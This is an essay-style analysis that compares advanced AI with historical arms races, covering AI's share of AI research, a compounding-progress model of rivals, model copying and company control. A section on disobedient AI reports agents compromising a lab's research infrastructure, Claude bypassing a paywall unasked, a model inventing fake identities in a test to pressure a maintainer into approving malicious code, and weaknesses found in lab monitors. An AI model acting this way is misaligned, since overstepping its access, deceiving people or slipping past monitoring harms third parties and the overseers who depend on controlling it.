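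That depends on the quality of the information. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to estimate the chance of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. The KGB judged its officers partly on how much they reported, so the officers filled the system with worthless data. Nobody could check its estimates either, because there had never been a surprise American attack to compare them with.

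## What advanced AI can do that none of these technologies could

Unlike railways, advanced AI already helps to design better versions of itself. It also costs almost nothing to copy once someone has trained it, and it sometimes acts against its instructions. Private companies lead its development and sell it to the public. Each of these differences has some precedent, and each undermines part of the advice that people draw from history.

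### AI that helps to build its successor

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work the AI did. Claude either collaborated with people on or led more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it entirely alone.

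A company that uses its own model to grade that model's contribution may well overstate it, but the same bias would presumably have inflated the grade for February too.

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 percent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

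None of this shows directly that AI is improving faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for direct evidence. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't surprise it (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other developers.

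Another reason for caution is that a new training method can speed up progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that progress on its index had already nearly doubled in speed in April 2024, about when developers began building reasoning models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Still, 1.4 times would be a substantial acceleration, and battleships did not speed up the design of later battleships.

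### Two rivals, six months apart

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this feedback could do to a race. Suppose that the leader's AI stands at 100 on some scale and its rival's at 80. If progress is steady, each gains 20 points every six months. If better AI speeds up research, each gains 25 percent of its present level instead. With *A* as the level and *t* counting half-years:

Steady: Aₜ₊₁ = Aₜ + 20

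Compounding: Aₜ₊₁ = 1.25 × Aₜ

| Years | Steady: leader | Steady: rival | Gap | Compounding: leader | Compounding: rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 | 140 | 120 | 20 | 156 | 125 | 31 |
| 2 | 180 | 160 | 20 | 244 | 195 | 49 |
| 3 | 220 | 200 | 20 | 381 | 305 | 76 |

If progress compounds, the capability gap nearly quadruples in three years, even though the rival still reaches every level exactly six months after the leader. The lags that Epoch AI and CAISI measure in months could therefore stay the same while the leader's advantage grew, because the leader's AI would improve more during each six-month lag.

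The delay grows if the rival improves more slowly. A rival with fewer chips that gained only 20 percent every six months would be a little over a year behind by the end of the table. Copying shortens the delay. If a rival growing at the full 25 percent could also copy a fifth of the gap every six months, through distillation or published methods, the gap would stay at 20.

The feedback isn't entirely new either. Factories use machine tools to make machine tools, and engineers design chips on computers, but people had to come up with the improvements. AI now does some of that work, though at OpenAI people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue.

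### What could keep the feedback small

Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up progress by the same amount. An argument from Kwa, a researcher at METR, implies that instant coding can at most double a project's output if half the work isn't coding and nothing can replace that half. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. Anthropic had thought doubling progress would take a far larger boost.

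Experiments also need chips. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease, and says the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. At Anthropic, human code review has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder. Anthropic considers a stall caused by energy or chip shortages unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, since many curves look exponential before they flatten.

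METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

If AI helps develop its successors even modestly, letting a rival go first becomes riskier. The Admiralty could let France start building *Gloire* first and still answer with the better *Warrior*, because *Gloire* couldn't help design France's next ship. This feedback also weakens the advice to worry more about diffusion than invention, at least for AI research. It strengthens the advice to protect the capacity to build, because the chips that train one model can run the copies that work on the next. Limits on training could still work, but negotiators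 would do better to agree on them while the rivals are close, because a leader with a growing advantage has less reason to sign.

### Copies without a factory

Copying a trained model only requires copying some files, and someone with suitable chips can use the copy almost at once. In contrast, a second *Dreadnought* needed about as much steel as the first, and BASF had to build a new works at Leuna to increase output much beyond Oppau's capacity. States have always copied each other's designs, but a copied design still took a lot of work to use. Soviet engineers had IBM's operating system and still needed about as long to adapt it as IBM had needed to write it.

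Chips still matter because they limit how many copies can work at the same time. If a model needs eight chips to run, someone with 80 chips can run ten copies, while a company with 800,000 can run 100,000. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies use something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users, about the same ratio as in this example. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every human working day. Udinmwen reports that by November the heaviest users' agents were costing up to $23,000 a day.

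Published AI models can be copied, which undermines any policy that depends on destroying or counting the finished product. The naval powers could scrap a battleship and be sure it was gone, and inspectors could watch a factory's nerve gas being destroyed. A developer that deletes a published model deletes only its own copy. Restrictions on chips can still limit new training and the number of copies, and developers can still share AI with allies over the internet while keeping the files themselves. Publishing a model is a more serious decision than any comparable one about a ship or a chemical works, because nobody can reverse it.

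Easy copying helps defenders too, because one good tool for repairing software can work in thousands of organisations. But every copy of a model has the same parameters, so all the copies share any fault. This matters most if the fault is that the model sometimes disobeys.

### Weapons that have to obey

Advanced AI could disobey orders, which a battleship or a radar set could not. People sometimes did disobey. Brazil's sailors mutinied in 1910, and Acheson's committee held up oil that Roosevelt had agreed to sell. But navies and governments have centuries of experience dealing with disobedience by people, and very little dealing with it in software.

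OpenAI has published several cases of misbehaviour by its agents. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) on its newest models for two weeks in response to a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It used the time to strengthen its monitoring.

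Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic confirmed Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked, to get vote counts from the state of Georgia for an internal statistics project. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute investigated and found no evidence of harm outside the test.

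It is hard to tell how common this is. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of the billion or more decisions agents made in August, or more than 20,000 actions. Many were probably clumsy rather than disobedient, and the figure leaves out anything the monitor missed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks probing OpenAI's equivalent system and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

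Most advice drawn from arms races assumes that the winner controls what it has built. If the winner can't control its AI, building it first may be dangerous for the winner as well, so the case for a crash programme is much weaker. Rules based on purpose, like those for chemicals, are also somewhat less effective, because they depend on what the owner intends and an AI agent can do damage that its owner never intended.

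The advice from 1914 to prepare a way of stopping holds up better, and OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop at least part of its work. But a pause on one model may not slow the company down. In August OpenAI restricted its newest model, Astra, after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra in certain training work fell by 59 percent, and other models took up about 85 percent of what it lost. Navies similarly turned to cruisers once the Washington treaty limited their battleships. Joint limits would therefore have to cover the chips, and fear of their own systems gives rivals a reason to agree to such limits that Britain and Germany lacked.

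### Companies in the lead

Private ownership of an important technology is the least novel of the four differences. Private companies built America's railways, BASF developed the Haber process, and Anglo-Persian found the oil Churchill wanted. Governments knew how to deal with these companies. Britain bought a controlling share in Anglo-Persian, Germany subsidised BASF, and European armies took over the railways when they mobilised.

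A farmer who bought BASF's fertiliser couldn't use it to build a rival ammonia works, but someone who pays for access to a frontier model can use its answers to train another model, or use it to break into a hospital's computers. An AI company that wants customers all over the world will therefore sell a dual-use product to many people its government would rather not supply.

The public also doesn't get the strongest models, and the companies largely decide what outsiders learn about their models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, to avoid helping other AI developers, is reasonable, but the public has to take METR's word for the main conclusion. British ministers in 1909 overestimated the German fleet, but they could at least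 read the German law that set its building rate.

Anthropic also judges whether its models have crossed the company's own warning thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators work inside the company. A leading company can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up, so governments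 needn't take these requests at face value, but they could still accept Anthropic's offer of access.

Governments lack information about advanced AI more than they lack authority over it. Treaties are weaker if the signatories don't know what their own companies have built, but regulation, export controls and public ownership all remain possible. In June 2026, a single order from the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models.

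### Whether organisations will still set the pace

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) agrees that AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. But it expects AI's effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did much worse in hospitals than in its developer's tests.

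If they are right, the widening gap in the two-rival model might hardly show up in the rivals' economies. Even if an AI system were twice as good, a hospital would still have to test it and a ministry would still have to rewrite its procedures before using it. The advice to train engineers and invest in diffusion would mostly hold after all.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that AI diffuses slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Anthropic's own figures give this reply some support, since going from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast organisational change. But Anthropic is a poor guide to how quickly a hospital will change, because it makes the tool, employs people who are unusually keen to use it, and has no patients who could die if an experiment fails.

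Both views could be correct about different kinds of work. AI research and hacking happen mostly on computers, so they can speed up without waiting for anyone else, while armies and ministries change at their usual pace. This would be difficult for governments, because an attacker's abilities could double in the time their departments take to approve software updates. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks, and their argument for it gets stronger the faster the models improve.
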